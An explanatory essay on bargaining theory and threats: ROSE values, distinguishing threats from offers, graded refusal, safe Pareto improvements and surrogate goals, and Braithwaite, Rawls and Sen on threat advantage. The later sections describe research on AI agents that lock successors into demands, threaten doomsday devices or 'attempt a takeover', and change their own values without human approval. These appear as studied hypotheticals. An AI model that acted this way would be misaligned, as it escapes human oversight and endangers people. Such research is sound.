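The Nash solution does not always have this property. Suppose the parties can choose plan A, worth 10 to party 1 and 4 to party 2, plan B, worth 2 and 8, or a lottery over the two. Without an agreement, both get 0. The dictator lottery gives each party 6, and (6, 6) is also the only ROSE point. The Nash solution is (9, 4.5), which gives party 2 less than the dictator lottery does. The conditions of de Clippel's guarantee for the Nash solution exclude feasible sets like this one. If disagreement gave party 2 −1,000 instead of 0, the Nash solution would be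 plan A with certainty, while the ROSE point would stay at (6, 6). If party 2's fallback were 6, party 1 could ask for no more than 6, and the ROSE point would move to (4, 7).

Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* uses the same restrained lottery as the basis for a theory of bargaining under private information. The theory yields the Shapley value as a special case when players can make payments. There is no extension of ROSE values to private information.

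### Several answers to one problem

A bargaining problem has one Nash solution but may have several ROSE points. For example, the frontier through the plans (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) has three ROSE points when d is (0, 0). One is the corner at (0.7, 0.7), which is also the solution under all the other rules. The others are at about (0.79, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.79).

On a smooth frontier, Nash's solution is a single point because curves along which his product of gains is constant bend away from the feasible set, so the highest one that reaches the set touches it only once. ROSE points are where the product of the sacrifices, (m1 − x1)(m2 − x2), stops rising or falling along the frontier. There can be several because curves along which this product is constant bend the same way as the frontier, so they can touch it more than once.

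Parties who agree to use ROSE points may therefore still disagree about which one. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over the choice, with each party's worst ROSE payoff as its new fallback. On the cornered frontier, the new disagreement point would be (0.5, 0.5), and the ROSE points of the second problem would give each party between 0.64 and 0.72. Further rounds would narrow the range. Diffractor hasn't proved that this always works, and it is unclear how it would work with more than two parties. A commenter objected that a stubborn party could hold out over whatever small difference remained.

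It is not known whether larger games without payments always have a ROSE point. Diffractor proved that equilibria of this type exist for a broad class of values, but the theorem requires a player's share to stay positive even when the weight on that player's utility falls to zero. The ROSE value fails this condition because it never exceeds a player's own best payoff, so it shrinks to zero along with the weight. The condition may not be necessary for existence. Smooth two-party bargaining problems always have a ROSE point, because the product of sacrifices is zero at both ends of the relevant part of the frontier and positive in between, so it has a maximum.

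### Conditional threats still pay

Threat resistance covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other player does. Suppose seller 2 can set its button to destroy 200 dollars of seller 1's income only if seller 1 goes to the beach. If seller 2 moves first, it can commit to the beach and arm the button. Seller 1's best reply is then the airport, where it earns 240 dollars instead of 300. S2 rises from 140 to 200, and the ROSE value moves from (560, 120) to (530, 150).

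The conditional button earns seller 2 an extra 30 dollars under the ROSE value, compared with 80 under the coco value. The gain from such threats is limited by the threatener's highest payoff in the game and does not grow with the harm, so a button that destroyed 1,000 dollars would earn no more. Seller 2 can never extract more than 200, and seller 1 can never extract more than 600. If both sellers could punish every reply except the one they wanted, the ROSE value would be (540, 140).

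Conditional threats need no special device. In an example that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use for another purpose, player 1 chooses between Top and Bottom while player 2 has three options:

| Player 2's choice | Payoffs if player 1 plays Bottom | Payoffs if player 1 plays Top |
|---|---|---|
| Left | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Middle | (0, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Right | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so the equilibrium is (0, 2). Without Top, the ROSE value would also be (0, 2). But a player 1 who moves first can commit to playing Top a third of the time. This lowers player 2's expected payoff for Middle, its favourite, from 2 to 2/3 and leaves its payoff for Left at 0. By also promising player 2 a payment of 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left, player 1 can make Left as attractive as Middle and earn 1/3. The ROSE value becomes (1/6, 11/6). Having Top available,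 though player 1 would never choose it for its own sake, therefore raises player 1's share by 1/6 under the ROSE value, compared with 1/2 under the coco value.

Removing this advantage entirely might not be desirable. A homeowner who will resist a burglar is making a conditional threat, and a rule that ignored it would favour burglars. Such cases are hard to separate from extortion, and a conditional penalty for refusing has much the same effect on incentives as a conditional reward for accepting.

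### The baker's price

A baker has made a loaf that Alice values at 4 dollars and that is worthless to the baker if she doesn't take it. In the one-sided case, the baker alone decides whether to hand it over. The baker's best alternative is worth nothing, so the ROSE price is zero, or a cent as a courtesy, and an honest baker could not stay in business at that price.

One reply is that Alice and the baker should bargain before the baker bakes. If the ingredients cost 1 dollar and Alice is sure to want the bread, the baker can decline to bake, so the price rises to about 1 dollar. If Alice has a 50% chance of wanting the bread, she could pay 1 dollar in any case, or 2 dollars only if she wants it. Either arrangement covers the expected cost but still leaves the baker with no profit.

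The price also depends on how the theorist describes the sale. Suppose it goes ahead only if the baker and Alice both name the same price. Each can now insist on a favourable price, so each has an ideal payoff of 4 dollars, and the ROSE price is 2 dollars. The only change is that the baker can commit to throwing the bread away unless Alice pays, which is itself a conditional threat. Anyone who applies the ROSE value must first decide which refusals to include among a player's actions, because the formula does not specify them.

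### Open gaps and an unpublished successor

The five-axiom proof covers only the case in which one player acts. Diffractor later noted that the same argument extends to two active players only with axioms that seemed too contrived to be fully satisfying. Nobody has shown that the value follows from simpler assumptions about how rational agents behave. The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the second player merely does what is best for itself, and a player who can commit to a policy in advance has no reason to accept that assumption. The ROSE value is therefore easier to defend as a norm that parties could adopt together than as a prediction of what they would do.

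In a comment, Diffractor announced a possible successor meant to avoid the problem of conditional threats, then found that it was vulnerable too. Diffractor replaced it with another candidate, said to be provably immune, that still needed a lot of work. As of September 2025, Diffractor's published sequences on the forum did not include this successor.

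## Telling threats from offers, refusing them and limiting their harm

Under the ROSE value, a party gains nothing from having a button that destroys utility whatever the other side does. Most bargaining happens without an arbiter who could apply such a rule, so the parties have to recognise threats themselves and decide how to respond. So far, a threat has meant a commitment to do something that a party would not do for its own sake. This definition depends on the threatener's motives. Philosophers who write about coercion usually ask instead whether the proposal makes the recipient worse off, but the baseline for that comparison is hard to specify.

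### Nozick's baseline

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) set the terms of the modern discussion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his account, P coerces Q into not doing A if P wants to keep Q from doing A, P credibly tells Q that P will respond to A in a way that makes A less attractive than refraining, and Q refrains partly to avoid that response.

These conditions do not separate threats from offers. A shopkeeper who gives bread only to people who pay also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying. "Your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's price for a cure. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if the outcome that the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and otherwise it is an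 offer. A passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so the robber makes a threat. A customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent makes an offer.

"Expected" can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

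Other philosophers have proposed different baselines:

- Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences settle the hard cases, they should settle every case. But customers would prefer free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who don't pay would then be threatening them.
- Alan Wertheimer compares the proposal with how the recipient ought to fare, which often means asking whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. A threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in.
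- David Zimmerman asks how the recipient would fare without the proposer's interference. An employer who offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island makes a coercive offer if the employer has prevented the building of boats.

Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline using the example of a merchant who raises prices, which *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, describes. The merchant leaves customers worse off than they expected, but is only making a poorer offer. Whether a price rise is a threat therefore depends on the baseline, just as who gains from an agreement depends on the disagreement point. David Gauthier's proviso, covered in a later section, supplies a moral baseline for bargaining.

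Some accounts try to do without a baseline. Joel Feinberg measured the pressure on the recipient's will, but by that measure a sufficiently tempting offer may also be coercive. Mitchell Berman holds that coercion is wrong when it would be wrong to carry out the threat. Blackmail is a difficult case for this view, because the blackmailer may have a right to reveal the secret.

### Threats and warnings

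Nozick also considered an employer who announces that the company will close if its workers vote for a union. Another handout in the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), sets out the possibilities. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay in business and commits to closing only to influence the vote. It is a warning if the employer would prefer to close and only wants to inform the workers. The case of an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote is less clear. Nozick's test is whether the employer decides to close partly to make voting for the union worse for the workers, and on that test the announcement is still a warning.

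The definition in terms of what a party would choose for its own sake agrees with Nozick here. It disagrees with the baseline test in other cases:

| Proposal | Would the speaker do it anyway? | Worse than the expected course? | Worse than the recipient is owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers will strike unless they get a rise | No, they lose wages | Yes, if work normally continues | No, unless they promised to work |
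| Customers will boycott a shop unless it changes a policy | No, if they still want the goods | Yes | No |
| A thief in a house will leave for 100 dollars, or else take goods worth 500 | Yes | No, the thief would have taken them | Yes |
| A firm will sell to a higher bidder unless its usual buyer matches the price | Yes | Yes | No, unless it promised to sell |

The strike and the boycott are threats in the bargaining-theory sense, although workers and customers may have every right to make them. The thief has no right to steal, but needs no commitment because theft is profitable. Under an equilibrium fallback, the theft would be treated as the ordinary result of failed talks. A rule that disregards only threats the speaker would lose by carrying out therefore doesn't protect against people who profit from harm. The firm's proposal would become a threat if the other bidder paid less and the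 firm committed to selling to that bidder out of spite.

The phrase "for its own sake" also contains an implicit baseline, which is what a party would do if it could not influence the deal. That depends on what the party expects the others to do. In Chicken, going straight is a driver's best choice only if they expect the other to swerve.

### Never giving in

Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves a local market. Leaving would cost Bob 200 dollars and earn Alice 300, while the advertisements would cost Bob 250. If Bob looks only at this one decision, he should leave. But Alice made the threat because she expected him to leave, and other rivals may try the same. If everyone knows that Bob never gives in, carrying out the threat would cost Alice 100 dollars and earn her nothing, so she has no reason to make it.

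The policy works only if Alice knows about it and responds to it. If she has already committed herself, or doesn't believe Bob, he loses 250 dollars. A more serious problem arises when each side thinks the other is making the threat. Suppose a union believes that its members deserve 60 of every 100 dollars that an agreement would create, and the firm believes that they deserve 50. The union thinks the firm is threatening to destroy the gains unless the members accept too little, and the firm sees the union's demand in the same way. If neither ever gives in to threats, they lose all the gains, however small their disagreement. The reference article *ultimatum game* points out that two people who reject everything below their fair share will get nothing even if one puts it at 5 dollars and the other at 4.99.

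The parties may also compete to commit first, which is called a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too. Each could instead commit to demanding 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But a system that will back down gives the other a reason to demand more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

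Resolving to ignore other parties' commitments doesn't end the race to commit first, because that resolution is itself a commitment. If I ignore your earlier demand, you have reason to ignore my resolution as well.

### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). A party should accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair deal. Suppose each party gets 12 under the fair deal and 8 without a deal. A party should reject a deal that gives it 9 and the other 14, because accepting would reward the demand, but it can accept one that gives it 10 and the other 11. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

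In a later version, a party accepts unfair offers with some probability. Suppose one party proposes a division of 100 dollars, the other can only accept or refuse, and both get nothing after a refusal. The responder considers 50 each fair, but the proposer demands 60. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under 60 × 5/6 = 50 dollars, slightly less than a fair proposal would have earned. The responder expects about 40 × 5/6 ≈ 33 dollars, but would get nothing by always refusing unfair offers.

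The table extends the rule to larger demands. It also shows how often people accepted the corresponding offers in a 10-dollar experiment reported in *ultimatum game*, with the sums scaled up to 100.

| Proposer demands | Rule: accept with probability | Proposer then expects | Responder then expects | People accepted | Proposer's average gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 96% | 48 |
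| 60 | just under 83% | just under 50 | 33 | 79% | 47 |
| 70 | just under 71% | just under 50 | 21 | 45% | 32 |
| 80 | just under 63% | just under 50 | 13 | 27% | 22 |
| 90 | just under 56% | just under 50 | 6 | 20% | 18 |

The margin below 50 should grow slightly with the demand, so that greedier proposals always earn the proposer less. People followed something close to this rule when the proposer demanded 60, but punished larger demands much more heavily. The heavier punishment may make sense if some other responders accept unfair offers, because a mild punishment would not deter proposers who hope to meet one of them.

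Graded refusal also handles honest disagreement better than blanket refusal. Suppose the responder thinks its fair share is 60, and the proposer offers 50. The responder accepts with a probability just under 40/50, or 80%, so about four in five such deals go through. The proposer, who now expects just under 40, could do slightly better by offering the full 60. But if proposers always did so, responders would gain by exaggerating what they consider fair. The proposer therefore has to keep offering 50, or offer 60 less than five times in six and otherwise make an offer the responder is sure to refuse.

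Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant that wastes less than graded refusal. Each party receives what the other considers fair for it. In the example, the proposer gets 40 and the responder 50, so both do better. But a party's idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so it can lower the other's share without losing anything itself. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post saw that this makes a new threat possible, much like the button that can be pressed without loss. Even a small penalty for unfair claims, as in Yudkowsky's version, removes this threat.

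The same reasoning works for any threat. Let F be what the threatener would get under the fair outcome, D what it gets if the other party gives in, and d what it gets if the other party refuses. Giving in with probability p makes the threat unprofitable if pD + (1 − p)d is less than F, which means

p < (F − d) / (D − d).

In the 100-dollar example, the limit is 50/60. If the proposer had a fallback of 20 dollars and a fair share of 60, the limit for a demand of 70 would be 40/50, or 80%. In the game of Chicken, a lone driver who goes straight gets 4, each driver gets 2 if both swerve, and each gets −10 if they crash. The limit is then 12/14, so a driver facing an opponent committed to going straight can safely swerve almost six times in seven. For Alice's threat against Bob, F is 0 because she had no claim on his market, so the limit is 100/400, or a quarter. If the advertisements were free,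 the limit would be zero, because graded refusal allows concessions only when carrying out the threat hurts the threatener.

The formula requires the threatener's payoffs and a value for F. Yudkowsky assumed that some account of fairness supplies F but did not derive one. *Ultimatum game* likewise presents the rule as an informal suggestion, not a consequence of any theory of rational choice. The rule protects whatever baseline a party already believes in, and some gains are lost because parties sometimes do refuse.

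### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

Parties can reduce the harm from those refusals without settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) with an example in which two countries both want to annex an oil-rich desert. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to press its claim. If both commissions send an army, a devastating war follows.

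The countries don't know what their commissions will decide, so they cannot agree on a compromise that is sure to be better for both. But they can instruct the commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were war. Each commission then faces the same choice as before and should press its claim in the same circumstances, but nobody dies if both press their claims. Each country must make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could arm and invade.

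The proof assumes that players never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the others do. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the zero and unit of each player's utility.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a numerical example based on Chicken. The original payoffs are on the left and the new ones on the right:

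| Player 1 | Player 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Dare | Swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve | Dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Swerve | Swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice. A player who expects to win 5 would refuse a coin toss to decide who dares, because it would give each player an average of 3, but has no reason to refuse the new game, which still gives the winner 5.

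In the original game, player 2 also has an action called Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it unprompted, but the two can use it to produce the new payoffs. Each writes down "Dare" or "Swerve", and they reveal their choices together. If only player 1 wrote "Dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 in return. Player 2 also concedes if only player 2 wrote "Dare", in which case player 1 pays 5, or if neither did, in which case player 1 pays 4. If both wrote "Dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

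Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract that depends on the choices they reveal. Under very mild assumptions, a safe Pareto improvement then exists for essentially every game in which the players' total payoff can vary.

### Surrogate goals

A single party can also redirect a threat. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that others threaten it instead of something the principal cares about. In the example that Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending 100 dollars on hostile advertisements. With the figures used above, and an agent that gives in 40% of the time, the results are:

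| Alice threatens to | If the agent gives in | If the agent refuses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | Alice +300, Bob −200 | Alice −100, Bob −250 | Alice +60, Bob −230 |
| Burn 100 dollars | Alice +300, Bob −200 | Alice −100, Bob 0 | Alice +60, Bob −80 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so she needs a small reason to switch to the new one. The agent can be slightly more willing to give in to the new threat, or less willing to give in to the old one. The second option is risky because if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens to run advertisements anyway, the agent won't respond as Bob would have wanted.

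Alice must also believe that the agent cares about burnt money. If the agent reasons that Bob loses nothing when she burns it, it will refuse more often, and Alice will go back to advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can avoid this mistake, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate threat. Explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better.

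A procedure with three separate prompts did too. The model first detects a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old as of 2026, so the comparison may not hold for newer models.

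Simulated conflict applies the same principle to a fight. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail they honour the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

### Whether each party would agree

Parties may all be afraid to adopt a safe Pareto improvement, even though it would benefit everyone. A party that accepts a safer form of conflict may worry that others will demand more because they have less to fear. Others may also refuse to take part and bargain harder against those who do, or insist on a different safe Pareto improvement that suits them better.

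*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who commit to computer programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program behaves normally towards players who don't renegotiate. Towards those who do, it makes its usual demand, but if the demands conflict, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts it if the other program proposes the same. In one of the Center's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a future AI system. One demands half of the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they still make these demands, but when the demands clash, both attempt a takeover without the device.

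DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, every player prefers to renegotiate, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. In the version of Chicken with payoffs of 4 and 0, a player who would have lost 10 in a crash gets at least 0 instead. The guarantee doesn't help two people who get nothing because they fail to agree on how to divide 100 dollars, since giving in completely would also leave them with nothing. A player can safely offer this guarantee because the other gains nothing by provoking a conflict that leaves it no better off than giving in.

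The result depends on three assumptions:

- The players choose their programs independently, so nobody can influence another's choice by committing first.
- No player expects others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The argument for this is that a player who bargained harder against renegotiators would lose the safer fallback, which was the reason to bargain harder.
- Each player can verify how another's program would have behaved against different programs.

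According to the Center, unpublished work suggests that the first assumption may be unnecessary. One objection to the second is that players might set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all. The Center also wants to rework one of the paper's algorithms because it offers the safer fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The third assumption is hard to satisfy, but surrogate goals might avoid it if others could simply check that an agent has the new goal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a related approach using commitments that others can check only afterwards.

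Another open question is what it means for a party not to raise its demands. Suppose an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safer arrangement, so taking part doesn't worsen the counterpart's position. The agent might still have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse. In that case the prospect of safer conflict has raised its demand, and may cause more conflict with those who refuse. Researchers disagree about whether an agent has to rule this out. If it does, the timing matters, because an agent that adopts a surrogate goal only after making its demands may have set them without having to fear the surrogate threat.

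Caspar Oesterheld has raised the further problem that showing a new way of bargaining beats the default doesn't show that parties should choose it over every other alternative. The Center also worries that developers could accidentally rule out these methods. For example, a blanket ban on an AI system changing its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve one.

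None of this makes the division fair. The agent that demanded 80% still demands 80%, and Alice still gains 60 dollars on average from threatening Bob. The Center counts this as an advantage, since the parties can make conflict safer without first agreeing on what is fair. To remove Alice's gain, Bob's agent has to refuse threats often enough. If it gave in to either kind of threat slightly less than a quarter of the time, Alice would lose by threatening. If she threatened anyway, Bob would lose about 50 dollars on average with the surrogate goal and about 240 without it. But the agent has to refuse burning threats only as often as it would refuse threats that could really hurt Bob. If it refuses them more often because they are harmless, Alice has a reason to go back to threatening him with the advertisements.

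## Threat advantage as a basis for fair division

Even when conflict is safer, the party with the stronger threat gets a larger share. Soon after Nash's papers appeared, moral philosophers began to ask whether this can be fair. Richard Braithwaite proposed a fair division that depends on how much the parties can harm each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem.

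### The pianist and the trumpeter

The example in Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, concerns two neighbours who disturb each other. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and an arbitrator has to divide the evenings between them. Their utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

| Who plays | Luke | Matthew | Luke − 1.2 × Matthew |
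|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 1/9 | −0.13 |
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 | 0.73 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 | −0.70 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 | 0.17 |

Both men most want to play alone and, failing that, to listen to the other. Luke's worst outcome is both playing at once, while Matthew's is silence.

Braithwaite found the solution geometrically, using the properties of a parabola, but algebra gives the same result:

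1. Find each man's maximin strategy. Luke guarantees himself 3/8 by playing on a random quarter of evenings. Matthew guarantees himself 1/5 by playing on a random fifth.
2. Find the strategy with which each man can hold the other down to that guarantee. Luke does this by playing 9/10 of the time, and Matthew by playing 5/8 of the time.
3. Set a common unit. If Luke switches from his cautious strategy to the hostile one while Matthew stays cautious, Luke gains 0.368. Matthew gains 0.307 from the corresponding switch. Braithwaite counts these gains as equal, so one unit of Matthew's utility is worth 1.2 of Luke's.
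4. Solve the zero-sum game over the difference in payoffs, shown in the last column. Each man does better by playing, whatever the other does, so the value is −0.13, the payoff when both play.
5. Divide the evenings so that the average difference is also −0.13.

In every 43 evenings, Matthew gets 26 and Luke gets 17.

Matthew has the advantage because he minds the noise less. If he plays over Luke's piano, he loses 1/9 and Luke loses 1. If Luke plays over Matthew's trumpet, Luke loses 1/2 and Matthew loses 8/9. Matthew therefore loses less by carrying out his threat than Luke does by carrying out his, and does about as much damage.

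The next table gives Matthew's share of the evenings under four rules and three assumptions about what happens without an agreement. In the last column, Matthew is as happy to play over Luke as to listen to him, so he loses nothing by carrying out his threat.

| Rule | Both play | Neither plays | Both play, at no cost to Matthew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 93% | 69% | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 64% | 56% | 67% |
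| Braithwaite | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| ROSE | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the two men would fall back on silence, Braithwaite's method gives Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, the reverse of the original division. The Nash solution still favours Matthew, partly because Luke enjoys listening more than Matthew does. ROSE gives them equal time because either man, if he moved first, could commit to playing every evening, and the other would then prefer to listen.

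### What Rawls and Sen objected to

John Rawls used Braithwaite's example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." The argument has three premises:

- The division depends on what would happen without an agreement.
- What would happen without an agreement depends on the parties' power to harm each other.
- A principle of justice must rank people's claims by features that have nothing to do with their power to coerce.

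The table supports the first premise for three of the rules, but an arbitrator can avoid the problem and still use a bargaining rule by choosing ROSE. A defender of Braithwaite might dispute the second premise, because the fallback also reflects how much each man dislikes noise, which seems relevant to a fair schedule. But the two never play at once under any schedule on offer, so how much Luke would suffer if they did affects only the strength of the threat against him. His enjoyment of Matthew's solos, however, affects how good each schedule is for him.

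Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's later defence of it. Rawls held that, over time, accidents of history give some people in every society bargaining advantages, and that these should not influence an agreement on principles for society's basic institutions. This claim is narrower than the slogan suggests. It does not imply that a wage negotiation is unfair merely because one side has the better fallback, provided that the surrounding institutions are just.

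Rawls kept a role for mutual advantage. In his 1958 article *Justice as Fairness*, he already held that inequalities are arbitrary unless everyone can reasonably be expected to benefit from them. Whether someone benefits depends on what their outcome is compared with. Luke's 17 evenings are better for him than constant noise and worse than an equal share. Rawls later measured advantage from an equal division, which is also a choice of baseline.

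Amartya Sen objects in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a good prediction of a bargain's outcome need not be a good judgment of whether that outcome is fair. Suppose an employer and an unemployed worker can produce 100 together. Without a job the worker would go hungry, which we can count as −60, while the employer would get 0. The formula for dividing money predicts that the worker will get 20 and the employer 80. Each gains 80 over the fallback, so the bargain is symmetric, and the prediction may well be right. Sen argues that the worker may still be exploited, because the worker's gain is measured from hunger.

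Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, extended this concern to families. A wife who would fare badly after a separation tends to get less within the marriage. She may get less still if the family undervalues her work, or if she gives little weight to her own welfare. Her consent is then weak evidence that the division is fair, because the disadvantages that weaken her position also shape her view of what she deserves.

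### Mutual advantage and impartiality

Brian Barry saw Braithwaite and Rawls as representatives of two traditions. As he describes them in *Theories of Justice* (1989), justice in the first consists of constraints on self-interest that benefit everyone, and justice in the second consists of terms that people could accept from an impartial standpoint. In *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, Pelligra illustrates the difference with a poor tenant who rents a damp, dilapidated flat because the alternative is the street. Both landlord and tenant gain from the lease, so it passes the test of mutual advantage. It passes Barry's test only if well-informed people on an equal footing could not reasonably reject the principle behind it.

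The mutual advantage tradition gives everyone a selfish reason to comply, but its terms vary with each party's power. The impartiality tradition avoids this, but it has to assume that people care about acting fairly even when they could get more by refusing.

Defenders of mutual advantage argue that terms that ignore real power will not last, because the stronger party will abandon them. Ken Binmore's *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) starts from this concern. Binmore argues that because nobody outside society enforces its social contract, the contract must be one that no one gains by breaking alone. He therefore takes the state of nature to be the status quo, the way people actually live now, and looks for reforms from which everyone gains. David Gauthier and James Buchanan also treat justice as a kind of bargain, but they use different starting points, which the next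 section covers.

Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, traces moral intuitions to fairness norms that people apply in small groups as automatically as they tie their shoelaces. People notice these norms mostly when someone applies them where they do not fit. Binmore compares such misapplication to a young jackdaw going through the motions of bathing on a marble table. On this view, Rawls's conviction about threat advantage might be a habit from small-scale life, so its strength would not show that it suits a whole society.

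The stability argument is too weak to justify Braithwaite's division in particular. If Luke expects Matthew to play on a given evening, he does better by listening (1/2) than by joining in (0). If Matthew expects Luke to play, he also does better by listening (2/9) than by joining in (1/9). Any schedule they both rely on is therefore self-enforcing, whether Matthew gets 17 evenings, 26 or none. Stability only rules out terms that leave someone worse off than they could be by walking away.

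Matthew could still try to change a schedule he disliked by playing over Luke for a few weeks. He would have an advantage in such a contest because the noise would hurt him less than Luke, and a similar advantage helps in Abreu and Pearce's model of stubborn bargainers. This is the better version of the stability argument, but it shows only that an equal schedule is vulnerable to pressure. A neighbour or a court could protect the schedule by punishing such campaigns.

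Some evidence suggests that equal division can arise without an arbitrator. Brian Skyrms simulated a population in which pairs meet at random and each person claims a third, a half or two thirds of a good. Both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole, and claims that earn more become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* reports that 62% of 10,000 random starting points led to a population in which everyone claims half. The other main result, also stable, was a mixture of people who claim a third and people who claim two thirds. But everyone in this model has the same fallback, so it explains equal division between people of equal power and does not settle Luke and Matthew's case.

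Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, accepts the appeal to stability but argues that it counts against the plain Nash solution. He proposes that people should receive enough to meet their basic needs, and that bargaining power should decide the distribution only above that level. People whose share does not cover their needs have little reason to go on cooperating. Suppose two parties divide 100 dollars with fallbacks of 40 and −40. The Nash solution gives them 90 and 10. If each needs 25, a floor at that level changes the division to 75 and 25, and both still gain. If the fallbacks are instead 80 and 0, the Nash solution is again 90 and 10. But stability would no longer support the same floor, because it would leave the stronger party with 75, less than it could get alone.

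Nash's and Gauthier's theories require that parties in identical positions get the same. John Thrasher argues that this symmetry is a substantive moral assumption that rationality does not imply. Without it, bargaining theory leaves many divisions open. A defender of threat advantage who relies on symmetry has therefore already appealed to something like impartiality, and has to explain why impartiality applies to equal threats but does not limit unequal ones.

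### Harm that costs nothing

The dispute is sharpest when one party can harm the other without any loss to itself, like the hot-dog seller with the button. Suppose party 1 can destroy 200 dollars of party 2's savings while the two are dividing 100 dollars. The formula gives party 1 all 100 dollars plus 50 dollars from party 2's savings. Each party gains 150 dollars over the fallback, so the deal is mutually advantageous and its gains are equal.

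Stability cannot justify this payment. Party 1 would get nothing if talks failed, so it has good reason to keep to a split of 50 each. It would demand more only because it expects party 2 to give in.

Binmore's status quo gives a more moderate answer that depends on history. If party 1 has never damaged party 2's property, the status quo does not include the 200-dollar loss, and the fallback is 0 for both. If party 1 has been destroying the property for years, the loss is part of the status quo, and stopping counts as a concession that deserves something in return. Party 1 therefore gains from a threat only if it has already been carrying it out. Serfs who negotiate their freedom would likewise have to compensate their lord. A defender can reply that reform has to start somewhere, and that lords who expect to lose everything will resist it. That is a strong reason to pay them, but it does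 not show that they are owed the payment, any more than a ransom is owed.

### People with nothing to bargain with

Some people can neither harm others nor offer them anything. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, and wrote that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. If party 1 can produce 100 dollars alone and party 2 can contribute nothing, the fallbacks are 100 and 0, there is no surplus, and every bargaining rule that respects the fallbacks gives party 2 nothing. Threat-resistant rules such as ROSE also give nothing to someone who has nothing to withhold.

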